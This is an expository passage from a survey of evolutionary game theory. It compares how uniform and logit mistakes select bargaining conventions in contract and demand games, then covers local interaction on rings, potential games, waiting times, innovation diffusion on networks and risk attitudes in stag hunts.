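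When mistakes are intentional, the two easy transitions no longer occur, because the players who erred would have ended up worse off. Leaving A now requires 75 per cent of row players to hold out for B, and leaving C requires 75 per cent of column players to do the same. B is now the easiest to leave, because it takes only 71 per cent of column players holding out for A. The tree that needs the fewest mistakes runs from C to B to A, so the population settles on A, which is the Nash solution because it has the largest product of payoffs.

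### The contract game when any mistake is possible

In the contract game, a mismatch earns nothing, so a lone deviator loses her whole payoff. By the rectangle formula for two populations, the logit escape cost is therefore the threshold times x if tenants err and the threshold times f(x) if landlords err.

The threshold depends on how tempting the mistakes are to the other side. If the convention is x and tenants err by naming another contract y, landlords follow once the share of erring tenants reaches

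f(x) / (f(x) + f(y))

A contract y that pays landlords more lowers this threshold. If tenants can err in any direction, the mistake that lowers it most is to ask for nothing, which would pay a landlord 4 and make the threshold f(x)/(f(x) + 4). Similarly, if landlords offer tenants the whole surplus, tenants switch once the share of landlords doing so reaches x/(x + 2).

Under uniform mistakes, the escape cost is the smaller of these two thresholds. The first falls and the second rises as x increases, so the convention that is hardest to leave is the one where they are equal. This requires f(x)/4 = x/2, the Kalai-Smorodinsky condition. This gives x = 1.236 in the example, where leaving requires mistakes by 38 per cent of either side. The selection of the Kalai-Smorodinsky division is Young's result, which Binmore, Samuelson and Young derived again under a related learning process in *Equilibrium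 Selection in Bargaining Models* (2003).

No further comparison of trees is needed here, because an escape by this route can end at any contract. Once enough tenants have asked for nothing, all the landlords may switch to demanding everything. Tenants then earn zero whatever they do, so they can drift to any contract without further mistakes, and the landlords follow.

Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, solved the same game under logit choice. Multiplying each threshold by the loss gives two costs with the same numerator:

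- if tenants err: x × f(x) / (f(x) + 4)
- if landlords err: f(x) × x / (x + 2)

The escape cost is the Nash product x × f(x) divided by the larger of f(x) + 4 and x + 2. Hwang and colleagues call the contract that maximizes it the Logit bargaining solution, which was new to bargaining theory. On the example frontier, f(x) + 4 is the larger number throughout, so tenants always make the mistakes. The escape cost is then x × (4 − x²)/(8 − x²), which is highest at x = 1.324, where landlords earn 2.246.

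Under the Logit solution, one side can end up worse off when it comes to value the surplus more. Suppose tenants and landlords divide a surplus worth 1 to either of them, on the straight frontier f(x) = 1 − x. By symmetry, each gets 0.5. If tenants come to value every share 10 per cent more, the whole surplus is worth 1.1 to them and the frontier becomes f(x) = 1 − x/1.1. In this range, the formula that Hwang and colleagues derive requires x + 1.1 = f(x) + 1, which gives tenants only 0.471 and landlords 0.571. Tenants do worse because their higher best possible payoff makes them easier to tempt, so fewer landlords have to err to draw them away from contracts in which they do well. This cannot happen under any of the three older solutions.

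### The contract game with intentional mistakes

If mistakes are intentional, tenants who deviate from x ask for more than x. Landlords dislike all such contracts, but they dislike the next one, x + δ, least. They give way once a share f(x)/(f(x) + f(x + δ)) of tenants insists on it, which is slightly above one half because f(x + δ) is slightly below f(x). Landlords who err can only push the contract down to x − δ, and tenants give way once a share x/(2x − δ) of landlords insists on it, which is also slightly above one half.

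Under uniform mistakes, the outcome depends on how far each threshold lies above one half. For small δ, the excess is about

- δ × s(x) / (4 × f(x)) if tenants err
- δ / (4 × x) if landlords err

Suppose one side gets x, the other gets f(x), and s(x) is the rate at which f(x) falls as x rises. The hardest convention to leave is the one that is equally hard to leave in either direction, where s(x)/f(x) = 1/x. The product x × f(x) is largest at the same point, so this convention is the Nash solution, as Naidu and colleagues found.

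Under logit choice, these small differences stop mattering. Each threshold is close to one half, and the losses are x for a tenant and f(x) for a landlord, so the escape cost is approximately

smaller of x/2 and f(x)/2

A contract is hardest to leave when the poorer side earns as much as possible. On a frontier where one side's gain is the other's loss, this happens when both sides earn the same, x = f(x). Hwang and colleagues prove that logit choice with intentional mistakes therefore selects the egalitarian solution, provided that the steps between contracts are small and the populations are large enough for the number of contracts.

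| Contract game | Any mistake possible | Intentional mistakes only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Kalai-Smorodinsky: tenant 1.236, landlord 2.472 | Nash: tenant 1.155, landlord 2.667 |
| Logit | Logit solution: tenant 1.324, landlord 2.246 | Egalitarian: tenant 1.562, landlord 1.562 |

The rules also differ in who breaks a convention. Take x = 1, where tenants earn 1 and landlords earn 3, and let the contracts lie 0.1 apart. The easier exit under each rule is in bold:

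| Rule | Cost if tenants err | Cost if landlords err |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, any mistake | 0.429, asking for nothing | **0.333**, offering everything |
| Logit, any mistake | **0.429**, asking for nothing | 1.000, offering everything |
| Uniform, intentional | **0.518**, asking for 1.1 | 0.526, leaving only 0.9 |
| Logit, intentional | **0.518**, asking for 1.1 | 1.579, leaving only 0.9 |

In the first row, the convention ends because a third of the landlords ask for nothing, and the tenants then adopt the new terms. With logit choice alone, the only change is that tenants ask for nothing instead, because they have less to lose. The last two rows show a more familiar conflict, in which poorly paid tenants hold out for slightly better terms until the landlords give in.

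*A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin*, a 2014 working paper by Hwang and Newton, explains the four results by how easily people make errors and how easily the other side responds to them. Only the second force matters under uniform mistakes, and only the first matters under intentional logit mistakes, because half the population must err before the other side responds, whichever bargain is the norm. The Logit solution depends on both forces, which explains its strange behavior.

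Two of the four solutions, the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain and the Logit solution, depend on contracts far from the one that prevails. If a law forbade contracts that pay tenants more than 1.6, all four solutions in the example would remain legal. But the tenants' payoff in the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain would fall from 1.236 to 1.109, because landlords could no longer offer tenants a payoff of 2, and conventions that pay tenants little would become harder to leave. The Nash and egalitarian bargains would stay the same, because intentional mistakes lead only to neighbouring contracts. The law would not change the Logit solution either, but that solution depends on the landlords' best payoff, much as the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain depends on the tenants' best payoff.

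The Nash result is more delicate than the egalitarian one because it depends on differences of one or two mistakes. With 100 people on each side and contracts 0.1 apart, leaving any convention takes between 51 and 53 intentional mistakes, and the contracts at 1.1 and 1.2 tie for the highest number. With finer steps, all the thresholds move closer to one half, and it takes larger populations to tell them apart. Under logit choice, the same population would lose a total of about 82 in leaving the egalitarian contract at 1.5, against about 75 for either neighbour and 58 for the contract at 1.1.

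### The demand game

In the demand game, a tenant who mistakenly asks for δ less than she could get still makes a deal and loses only δ. If she asks for too much, she loses her whole payoff, because her demand and the landlord's add up to more than the surplus.

Greedy mistakes are much more effective, though. Suppose a share z of tenants demand x + δ. A landlord who insists on f(x) makes a deal only with the other tenants and earns (1 − z) × f(x). A landlord who gives way asks for f(x + δ) and gets it from everyone. She prefers to give way once z reaches

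(f(x) − f(x + δ)) / f(x), or about δ × s(x)/f(x)

In the contract game, a landlord who switched would have lost her deals with the tenants who still ask for x, so half of the tenants had to err. Here a small minority is enough. If 100 landlords and 100 tenants have settled on x = 1.2 and contracts lie 0.1 apart, nine greedy landlords can lead the tenants to lower their demand to 1.1, compared with 53 in the contract game.

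When some tenants mistakenly ask for less than x, landlords have little reason to change their demands. A landlord who raises her demand slightly gets a little more from those tenants but loses her deals with all the tenants who still ask for x, so she gains overall only when nearly all tenants ask for less.

There are four ways to leave a convention. For small δ, their costs per member of the side that errs are:

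| Mistake | Threshold | Loss per deviator | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants demand more | δ × s(x)/f(x) | x | δ × s(x) × x/f(x) |
| Landlords ask for less | almost 1 | δ × s(x) | δ × s(x) |
| Landlords demand more | δ/x | f(x) | δ × f(x)/x |
| Tenants ask for less | almost 1 | δ | δ |

The first two mistakes raise x and the other two lower it. Under uniform mistakes, only the thresholds matter, and those of the greedy mistakes are far smaller, so it makes no difference whether modest mistakes are possible. The convention that is hardest to leave satisfies s(x)/f(x) = 1/x, which is again the Nash solution. Young reached this result for the demand game in 1993, and *Equilibrium Selection in Bargaining Models* confirms it. Naidu and colleagues extend the intentional version to games between the contract game and the demand game. In these games, compatible demands that leave part of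 the surplus unclaimed earn only a fraction of what people asked for. With equally large populations, the Nash solution prevails for any fraction from 0 (the contract game) to 1 (the demand game).

Under logit choice, a modest mistake by nearly everyone and a greedy mistake by a few have costs of the same order, since both are proportional to δ. Hwang and Rey-Bellet worked out what follows. These are the logit costs in the example, in multiples of δ:

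| Mistake | Effect on x | At x = 1.155 | At x = 1.342 | At x = 1.562 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants demand more | up | 1.00 | 1.64 | 3.12 |
| Landlords ask for less | up | 2.31 | 2.68 | 3.12 |
| Landlords demand more | down | 2.31 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Tenants ask for less | down | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If any mistake is possible, the lowest cost of moving up equals the lowest cost of moving down at x = 1.155, the Nash solution. Uniform mistakes give the same answer, but in that case landlords' greedy demands move the contract down. Here tenants, who are the poorer side at this contract, cause the transitions in both directions, upwards by demanding more and downwards by asking for less.

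This holds in general. When x is smaller than f(x), tenants' mistakes have the lower cost in both directions, and the costs in the two directions are equal if s(x) × x/f(x) = 1. When x is larger than f(x), landlords' mistakes have the lower cost, and the costs in the two directions are equal only if s(x) = f(x)/x. Both equations are the Nash condition.

Intentional mistakes remove the second and fourth rows. Tenants can then only push the contract up, and landlords can only push it down. At the Nash solution, the cost of moving up is still 1.00, but the cost of moving down has risen to 2.31. The Nash bargain is no longer the hardest to leave, and the population moves towards contracts that are better for tenants. The two remaining costs are equal when

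s(x) × x/f(x) = f(x)/x, or s(x) = (f(x)/x)²

In the example, the equation is 2x = ((4 − x²)/x)², which gives tenants 1.342 and landlords 2.199. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that this new solution lies strictly between the Nash and egalitarian solutions whenever those two differ.

| Demand game | Any mistake possible | Intentional mistakes only |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash: tenant 1.155, landlord 2.667 | Nash: tenant 1.155, landlord 2.667 |
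| Logit | Nash: tenant 1.155, landlord 2.667 | New solution: tenant 1.342, landlord 2.199 |

### Two routes to a more equal split

Under logit choice, intentional mistakes make the division more equal in both games, but for different reasons. In the contract game, they change the thresholds. When tenants and landlords can each offer the other side everything, the number of mistakes needed to leave a norm depends on how tempting those offers are. Intentional mistakes bring both thresholds to one half, and then only the losses matter. The poorer side loses less by holding out, so it keeps pushing for a larger share until it is no longer poorer.

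In the demand game, the thresholds for greedy mistakes are unequal even when mistakes are intentional, and they still pull the bargain towards the Nash solution. If any mistake is possible, tenants lower their own share by asking for less, which loses them little. If mistakes are intentional, landlords have to push the tenants' share down, and they risk their own larger payoff by doing so. This protects the tenants, but the unequal thresholds keep the bargain from reaching equality.

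Equality requires mistakes that are both intentional and sensitive to losses. When mistakes are uniform, making them intentional does not change the outcome of the demand game, and in the contract game of the example it reduces the tenants' payoff from 1.236 to 1.155. Experiments with human subjects find some evidence of both properties.

### When one side is larger

These results assume equally large populations. Naidu and colleagues find that with intentional uniform mistakes, the smaller side gets the better bargain. A given share of a small group is fewer people, so it takes fewer mistakes to reach that share, and the group gains from the transitions that its own mistakes cause.

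In the demand game with N tenants and M landlords, the number of tenants who must err is N × δ × s(x)/f(x), and the number of landlords is M × δ/x. The two numbers are equal at the x that maximises x^M × f(x)^N, a Nash product weighted in favour of the smaller side. With twice as many landlords as tenants, tenants in the example get 1.414 instead of 1.155, and landlords get 2.

The effect is far stronger in the contract game, where both thresholds are near one half. With 100 tenants, 200 landlords and contracts 0.1 apart, moving up from any contract below 1.9 takes at most 67 tenants, while moving down always takes at least 103 landlords. The population therefore moves up to the contract at 1.9, which leaves landlords 0.39. If the two groups differ even slightly in size, sufficiently fine steps between contracts lead to a similarly one-sided outcome.

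Logit choice dampens this effect, because tenants who earn a lot also have a lot to lose. With intentional mistakes, the balance in the contract game is where the two sides earn the same in total, N × x = M × f(x). With half as many tenants as landlords, each tenant earns 1.766, twice a landlord's 0.883. In the cash-and-card town, the relative size of the two sides did not affect selection under logit choice, because either side could cause both kinds of transition. With intentional mistakes, only one side can cause each transition, so relative size matters again.

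### The units of utility

In bargaining theory, a person's payoffs are usually utilities, numbers that represent her preferences. Doubling all of one person's utilities does not change her preferences, and it is widely held that units of utility cannot be compared between people. A solution that depends on these units therefore seems to depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions avoid this problem because rescaling one side's payoffs does not change which contract they select.

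Logit choice does not avoid it. Suppose that every contract pays tenants twice as much as before and landlords the same. The table lists the selected contract by what tenants would have earned from it in the old units:

| Game and rule | Original payoffs | Tenants' payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Contract game, uniform | 1.236 | 1.236 |
| Contract game, uniform, intentional | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| Contract game, logit | 1.324 | 1.236 |
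| Contract game, logit, intentional | 1.562 | 1.236 |
| Demand game, logit | 1.155 | 1.155 |
| Demand game, logit, intentional | 1.342 | 1.188 |

Doubling makes tenants' losses larger relative to landlords', so tenants err less often and end up with worse contracts. Three of the contract-game rules now give the same value, 1.236, because both sides have the same best payoff, 4, so equal fractions of it are equal payoffs.

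The demand game under ordinary logit choice is an exception, because its selected contract is the Nash solution whatever the payoff units. The units still determine whose mistakes are the easier way to leave that contract. If tenants' payoffs were tripled instead of doubled, tenants would earn more than landlords at the Nash contract, and landlords' mistakes would become the easier way to leave it.

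Hwang and colleagues reply that the model can be used to compare payoffs between people. Payoff losses determine how likely each person is to deviate, and comparing these probabilities across people is not arbitrary. If a tenant and a landlord deviate equally often when each stands to lose one unit, then a unit means the same for both for the model's purposes.

This answers the charge that the predictions are meaningless, since beta times the payoff can in principle be estimated from how often people err. It does not justify calling the outcome fair. The model uses the same beta for both sides, and for real tenants and landlords that is an assumption about behaviour which may be false. If the two sides have different precisions, the contract game with intentional mistakes settles where

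tenants' beta × x = landlords' beta × f(x)

so the sides end up with equal payoffs only if they are equally sensitive to losses. Suppose payoffs are in money and tenants are twice as precise as landlords, perhaps because they are poor and can't afford to experiment. The egalitarian contract then gives way to the one at x = 1.236, where a landlord earns twice as much as a tenant.

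## Neighbours on a ring, and how long a change takes

In every model so far, people react to the whole population or to everyone on the other side of the market. In practice, they often react to far fewer people, such as the colleagues whose files they have to open. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how much it matters who interacts with whom. A ring is the simplest network that shows the effect.

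N people sit in a circle, and each plays a two-strategy coordination game with her left and right neighbours. She uses the same strategy with both and adds up the two payoffs. This time a1 is larger than a2, so convention 1 is risk-dominant. The numbers below use N = 20 and a game in which two neighbours earn 3 each if both play strategy 1, 2 each if both play strategy 2, and nothing if they differ, so a1 = 3 and a2 = 2. One person revises at a time, and costs are totals, not amounts per member.

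A reviser can find herself in only three situations:

| Neighbours who play 1 | Strategy 1 earns | Strategy 2 earns | Loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2 × a2 = 4 |
| One | 3 | 2 | a1 − a2 = 1 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 2 × a1 = 6 |

### One mistake in one direction, ten in the other

Suppose everyone plays strategy 2 and one person switches to strategy 1 by mistake. Each of her neighbours now has one neighbour on each strategy and does better with strategy 1. Once one of them switches, both strategy-1 players also have one neighbour on each strategy, so neither gains by switching back, and the block can grow at both ends until it fills the ring. Leaving convention 2 therefore takes one mistake under uniform mistakes and a total payoff loss of 2 × a2 = 4 under logit choice, whether the ring has 20 people or 20 million. No path has a smaller total loss, because the first person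 to switch always loses 4.

The first deviator may switch back before either neighbour joins her. Her mistake spreads if one of them revises before she does, which happens about two times in three.

Leaving convention 1 is much harder. Anyone with at least one neighbour on strategy 1 prefers strategy 1, so two adjacent strategy-1 players never want to switch, and the strategy spreads from them again. The population leaves only when no such pair remains. There are N pairs at the start, and each switch to strategy 2 breaks up at most two. A person who switches without making a mistake already has two neighbours on strategy 2, so she breaks up none. Under uniform mistakes, leaving therefore takes at least N/2 mistakes, which is 10 here. Ten are enough if every other person errs, because the ten people between them can then switch without making a mistake.

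Under logit choice those ten scattered mistakes would lose 6 each, or 60 in total. It is much cheaper for one person to err and for the mistake to creep round the ring. The first deviator loses 6, the next eighteen lose 1 each, and the last loses nothing because both her neighbours have left. The total is 24, and in general

logit cost of leaving convention 1 = N × (a1 − a2) + 2 × a2

Between these two extremes, deviations can start in k separate places and spread until the blocks of people who have switched meet. The first person to switch in each place loses 2 × a1, the last person to switch where two blocks meet does so without loss, and the other N − 2k people lose a1 − a2 each. The uniform cost is N − k, and the logit cost is N × (a1 − a2) + 2 × a2 × k.

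| Starting places | Uniform cost | Logit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | **24** |
| 2 | 18 | 28 |
| 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | **10** | 60 |

Each additional starting place replaces two mistakes at the edge of a block with one mistake by someone whose neighbours both still follow the convention. That is one mistake fewer under uniform mistakes, but under logit choice it replaces two losses of 1 with a loss of 6. For any step cost c(d), scattered mistakes have a lower total cost than a single block if c(2 × a1) is less than twice c(a1 − a2), and a higher one if it is more. As in the cash-and-card town, a record of who moved would help to tell the rules apart, because the convention breaks down in many places at once under uniform mistakes and at the edges of one growing block under logit choice.

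Both rules select convention 1, by 10 to 1 and by 24 to 4. Weidenholzer's survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010) gives Ellison's result for uniform mistakes when people play with r neighbours on each side. Establishing the risk-dominant convention takes at most r adjacent mistakes. Leaving it takes at least N/(r + 1), because the strategy survives if any r + 1 adjacent people still play it. The risk-dominant convention therefore prevails whenever N is larger than (r + 1)². *Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports a laboratory version in which people placed around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, while fixed groups of three settled on the payoff-dominant one.

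### The potential of a network

Blume (1993) showed that logit choice in a potential game favours the states with the highest potential. This result does not require everyone in the population to meet everyone else.

The potential of a network is a sum over its links. A link contributes a1 if both people play strategy 1, a2 if both play strategy 2, and 0 if they differ. When someone switches, the potential changes by exactly what she gains or loses, because only her own links change. Under logit choice, the probability of that switch divided by the probability of the switch back is exp(beta × her gain). So if each state has a long-run weight of exp(beta × potential), the flows in both directions between any two neighbouring states are equal, and the weights don't change. Physicists call this process Glauber dynamics. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012)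 points out that the Ising model of magnetism is a coordination game on a network in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

On the ring of 20, the potential is 60 at convention 1 and 40 at convention 2, so the long-run odds are exp(20 × beta) in favour of convention 1. The escape costs, 24 from convention 1 and 4 from convention 2, also differ by 20. The cost of a step minus the cost of undoing it equals the fall in potential, so every path from convention 1 to convention 2 costs exactly 20 more than the same path in reverse. The cheapest way into convention 1 costs 4, so the cheapest way out is that path reversed, which costs 24. This also proves that no other route is cheaper than the single block.

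Uniform mistakes have no potential on the ring. If they had one, the mistakes in any loop of switches would add up to the same total in both directions, and in the following example they don't. Ann and Bea are neighbours and both play strategy 2. Ann's other neighbour always plays 1, and Bea's always plays 2. In one direction, Ann switches to 1, then Bea does, then Ann switches back, then Bea does. The only mistake is Ann's switch back, when both her neighbours play 1. It counts as 1 under uniform mistakes and as 6, the payoff she loses, under logit choice. In the other direction, Bea switches to 1, then Ann does, then Bea switches back, then Ann does. Bea loses 4 when she first switches, and each of them loses 1 when switching back. The total is again 6 under logit choice, but it is now 3 under uniform mistakes.

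The difference in potential between the two conventions is the number of links times a1 − a2, whatever the shape of the network. If the same 20 people each played two games with randomly drawn members of the group, the logit odds would still be exp(20 × beta). But the escape cost would be about 17.3 instead of 4 for convention 2, and about 37.3 instead of 24 for convention 1. Under logit choice, rearranging the links changes how long the population takes to move, but not the long-run odds between the two conventions. Under uniform mistakes, it changes the long-run odds as well, because the gap between the escape costs is 9 on the ring and 4 in the mixed group.

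### Games in which the ring ends the disagreement

A convention that spreads from a single mistake is hard to beat, even under an unusual rule for mistakes. Weidenholzer illustrates this with a mixed population of 101 people and the same thresholds as in the example game. Leaving convention 2 takes 40 mistakes and leaving convention 1 takes 60. Suppose people err less often in convention 2, with probability e² instead of e, perhaps because they are more content there. Each of the 40 mistakes then counts double, so convention 2 prevails by 80 to 60. On a ring of 101 people, the same doubling only raises the count for leaving convention 2 from 1 to 2, against 51 for leaving convention 1, so convention 1 still prevails. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with the general argument that if entering a convention takes a fixed number of mistakes and leaving it takes a number that grows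 with N, the details of the noise stop mattering in a large enough population.

The ring also removes the disagreement in Young's three-strategy game, where uniform mistakes selected convention 2 and logit choice selected convention 3. With two neighbours each, one person who plays 3 by mistake in convention 2 is enough to start a spread, because her neighbour earns 8 + 5 = 13 by following and 5 + 7 = 12 by staying. In convention 3, the damaging mistake was strategy 1. If one person makes it, her neighbours switch to strategy 2, but the people at the edge of this group soon prefer 3 again, and eventually everyone returns to 3. A single mistake is therefore not enough to leave convention 3. Logit choice also selects convention 3 on the ring, because the first deviator loses 4 in convention 2 and at least 6 in convention 3.

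Such agreement is not guaranteed with three or more strategies. Weidenholzer also describes games in which people on a ring end up using different strategies side by side.

### When several people revise at once

Blume's result requires people to revise one at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, extended the analysis to any rule about who may revise when. They define the waste of a joint move as the sum of the payoffs that revisers give up by not choosing best replies to everyone else's current actions. The stochastically stable states are again the roots of the trees with the least total waste. Under these more general revision rules, logit choice need not select the state with the highest potential.

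Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, give an example from a 2014 paper by Coucheney and colleagues. Two people choose between A and B. Each earns 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. The shared payoff is the potential, so (B, B) is the only state that does not maximise it. If one person revises at a time, the long-run share of time spent at (B, B) goes to zero as beta grows.

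When both players revise together from (A, A), each sees the other on A and is indifferent, so each picks B half the time. A quarter of these joint revisions therefore lead to (B, B) with no waste. If both revise in half of the periods and one random person revises in the others, the pair spends 1/21 of its time in (B, B) even as noise vanishes, although (B, B) is not an equilibrium. The example depends on indifference. It also exposed a missing assumption in the convergence theorem of the 2010 paper, which Alós-Ferrer and Netzer correct by requiring every equilibrium to be strict, meaning that a lone deviator always loses something.

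Convention 2 is still not selected on the ring when people can revise simultaneously. Someone who switches to strategy 2 at the same moment as her neighbour loses as much as if the neighbour had stayed, so the total loss is never greater when they switch one after the other. The escape costs remain 4 and 24 as long as each person sometimes revises alone. In *Robust stochastic stability* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove that logit choice selects the potential maximiser under any revision rule in symmetric two-action games where an action becomes more attractive as others adopt it.

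If everyone always revises at the same time, the ring can flip back and forth. When the odd seats play 1 and the even seats play 2, everyone's best response is to switch, and this repeats until mistakes break the pattern. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) nevertheless proves that some long-run averages, including the average share of people who play strategy 1, are the same as when people revise one at a time. This holds if the network splits into two groups with links only between them, as a ring with an even number of seats does. The averages match because the odd seats always respond to the even seats' last choices and vice versa, so the population in effect runs two separate copies of the usual process in alternation.

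The 2010 paper also finds that the result fails for games that only nearly have a potential, such as weighted potential games. In these, each person's gain is the change in the potential multiplied by her own constant. The single buyer and seller who could use cash or cards play such a game. When the seller earns 5 with cards, the constants are 11 for her and 20 for the buyer. The potential is then higher at cards (about 0.005) than at cash (0), yet the pair settles on cash under logit choice.

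### From escape costs to waiting times

Expected waits grow like exp(beta × escape cost) in the limit of vanishing noise. For two players under logit choice, *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (2010) proves a matching result at every level of noise. The time until play is nearly independent of where it started is of order exp(beta × d), where d is the smallest change in potential between neighbouring states.

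Under uniform mistakes with probability e, the wait to leave convention 2 grows like 1/e on the ring with two neighbours. In the fully mixed population of 20 it grows like 1/e⁸, and for large N the exponent is about 0.4 × N. Ellison concluded that with uniform matching in a large population, history largely determines what people play. When people interact only with their neighbours, a population can reach the risk-dominant convention soon enough for the long-run prediction to be useful.

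Orders of magnitude in the limit are a poor guide to how long a change takes at a given error rate, so the estimates below are for the example game. Everyone starts on strategy 2, and under each rule 5 per cent of the first people to revise make a mistake. Time is measured in revisions per person until half the population plays strategy 1.

| | Long ring | Mixed population of 20 | Mixed population of 1,000 |
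|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | about 5 | about 90,000 | more than 10²⁰⁰ |
| Logit choice | about 8 | about 23 | more than a million |

Change spreads quickly on a ring because mistakes start blocks all along it at the same time. In each round of revisions, about one person in 20 makes a mistake, two thirds of these mistakes start blocks that take hold, and each block gains almost two people per round. A longer ring has more gaps to fill but also proportionately more starts. If mistakes become a hundred times rarer, the change takes only about ten times as long on a long ring, because the few blocks that do start have more time to grow before they meet.

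Logit choice is slower on the ring because a person with one neighbour on each strategy earns only 1 more from strategy 1 than from the other. With these numbers she picks strategy 1 68 per cent of the time, so people at the edges of a block playing it often switch back.

In the mixed population of 20, escape is thousands of times faster under logit choice than under uniform mistakes, because an error becomes more likely as more of the others play strategy 1. Both rules start with a 5 per cent chance of error. Once seven others play strategy 1, a reviser still picks it only 5 per cent of the time under uniform mistakes, but 44 per cent of the time under logit choice, because it is now almost as good as the alternative. Escape costs alone would not have shown this difference, since they are in different units under the two rules.

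### Fast change in a mixed population

Kreindler and Young (2011), in the working paper *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (published in a journal in 2013), asked whether noise has to be tiny for the theory to make sharp predictions. They use logit choice in a fully mixed population where everyone starts with the status quo. The payoff is 1 for coordinating on the status quo, 1 + gain for coordinating on an innovation, and 0 for a mismatch. They call selection fast if the expected number of revisions per person until a majority has adopted the innovation stays below the same bound for every population size.

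If a share x has adopted, the next reviser chooses the innovation with probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(beta × (1 − (2 + gain) × x)))

In a large population, x therefore changes by about f(x) − x per round of revisions. On a graph, adoption grows wherever the curve f lies above the diagonal and stops where they meet. With little noise, they meet near zero, at a tipping point, and near full adoption. The population then gets stuck at the low crossing for a time that grows exponentially with N. More noise raises the low end of the curve until the low crossing and the tipping point merge and disappear. Adoption then rises steadily, whatever the population size.

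When the gain is close to zero, the curve is steepest at x = 1/2, where its slope is beta/2. If beta is at most 2, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once, above one half for any positive gain. At beta = 2, a reviser who sees nobody using the innovation picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12 per cent. So if at least 12 per cent of revisers choose the innovation by mistake when nobody uses it yet, an innovation with any positive gain spreads fast.

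With fewer errors, the gain has to be larger. For payoffs of 3 and 2, the gain is 50 per cent, and the critical initial error rate, at which the curve just touches the diagonal, is about 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, a large population stalls with about a tenth of its members on strategy 1, which is why the table shows a million revisions for 1,000 people. At 10 per cent, half the population has switched after about seven revisions per person, and the share settles at about 95 per cent.

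For an initial error rate of 5 per cent, the critical gain is about 74 per cent. With a gain of 100 per cent, a majority adopts after about 13 revisions per person. Adoption takes seven of these to rise from 7.5 to 17.5 per cent, where the curve lies just above the diagonal. Kreindler and Young prove that as the gain falls towards the critical value, the time spent in this bottleneck grows like one over the square root of the difference between the two. They estimate that when the initial error rate is about 5 per cent, it typically takes 20 to 50 revisions per person for most people to adopt. They note that Ellison's simulations on rings and lattices, which use uniform mistakes, give similar figures.

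On a ring, small groups establish the new convention independently of everyone else, but in the mixed population, noise is strong enough that the old convention is no longer a rest point. An escape cost measures how hard it is to leave a rest point, so it does not apply once the old convention has stopped being one. Below the critical noise level, large mixed populations stay at the old convention for as long as the theory of rare mistakes implies. The results showing fast change therefore support the selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium only where people err often or the improvement is large.

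People who look at only a few others can also change quickly. Suppose each reviser responds to a random sample of the population. If the gain exceeds the sample size minus 2, a single adopter in the sample makes adoption the better choice, and selection is fast at any noise level. When adopters are rare, samples that over-represent them raise the chance of adoption more than samples that under-represent them reduce it. Kreindler and Young find the same pattern with uniform mistakes. In the example game with samples of two and 5 per cent mistakes, half of a large population switches after about three revisions each, but would practically never do so if everyone saw the whole population.

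### Networks nobody has mapped

Most real networks are neither rings nor fully mixed. Kreindler and Young describe work by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi on logit choice with vanishing noise, in which local clusters speed up the move to the better convention and long-distance links slow it down. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest in well-connected networks, because one infected contact is enough to pass on a disease. A person with many contacts wants to switch conventions only after a sizeable share of them have switched.

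Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, look for guarantees that hold for every network without isolated people. They again use logit choice, and assume that a person's error rate depends on the share of her neighbours who have adopted, not on how many neighbours she has. If the initial error rate is at least 5 per cent and the gain is more than 83 per cent, the expected wait has a bound that does not depend on the network's size or shape. With an initial error rate of 5 per cent and a gain of 200 per cent, the bound is 55 revisions per person. They measure adoption as the chance that a random link leads to an adopter, so well-connected people count for more.

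These are worst-case figures, and the method behind them cannot give a bound below 2 divided by the error rate, which is 40 revisions at 5 per cent. Actual change can be much faster. The example game's gain of only 50 per cent is too small for the guarantee to apply, yet the ring needs about eight revisions per person. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks*, later established a bound that also holds for directed networks, in which one person may watch another without being watched in return.

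## Stag hunts with other kinds of error

When one population plays a two-strategy game with linear payoffs, uniform mistakes and logit choice always favour the same equilibrium. Both rules assume that people rank actions by average payoff, and that only the payoff a mistake loses can affect how likely it is. Stag hunts are a good place to drop these assumptions, because a taste for risk or contentment with current earnings could plausibly change whether the safe or the efficient equilibrium is favoured.

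We return to the worked game with payoffs (4, 0) and (2, 3). Equilibrium 1 is payoff-dominant, and equilibrium 2 is risk-dominant, so equilibrium 2 prevails under both rules when only average payoffs count. Strategy 2 is also the maximin strategy, since it never earns less than 2.

### People who like or dislike risk

Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average payoff with the entropic risk measure, a standard way to value an uncertain payoff:

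value = (1/r) × ln(average of exp(r × payoff))

The number r measures a person's attitude to risk. For small r, the value is roughly the average payoff plus r/2 times the variance, so someone with a positive r likes uncertainty and someone with a negative r dislikes it. At r = 0 only the average counts. Someone with r = 0.1 values an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.2, compared with the average of 2. The only uncertainty in the model is whom one will meet.

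Revisers follow either rule as before, but with these values in place of average payoffs. At a convention there is no uncertainty, so a lone deviator still loses 2 in equilibrium 1 and 3 in equilibrium 2. Between the conventions, r bends the line along which the loss falls, and so moves the point where it reaches zero. Strategy 1 becomes the better choice once the share playing it reaches

x* = (exp(3r) − 1) / (exp(4r) − exp(2r) + exp(3r) − 1)

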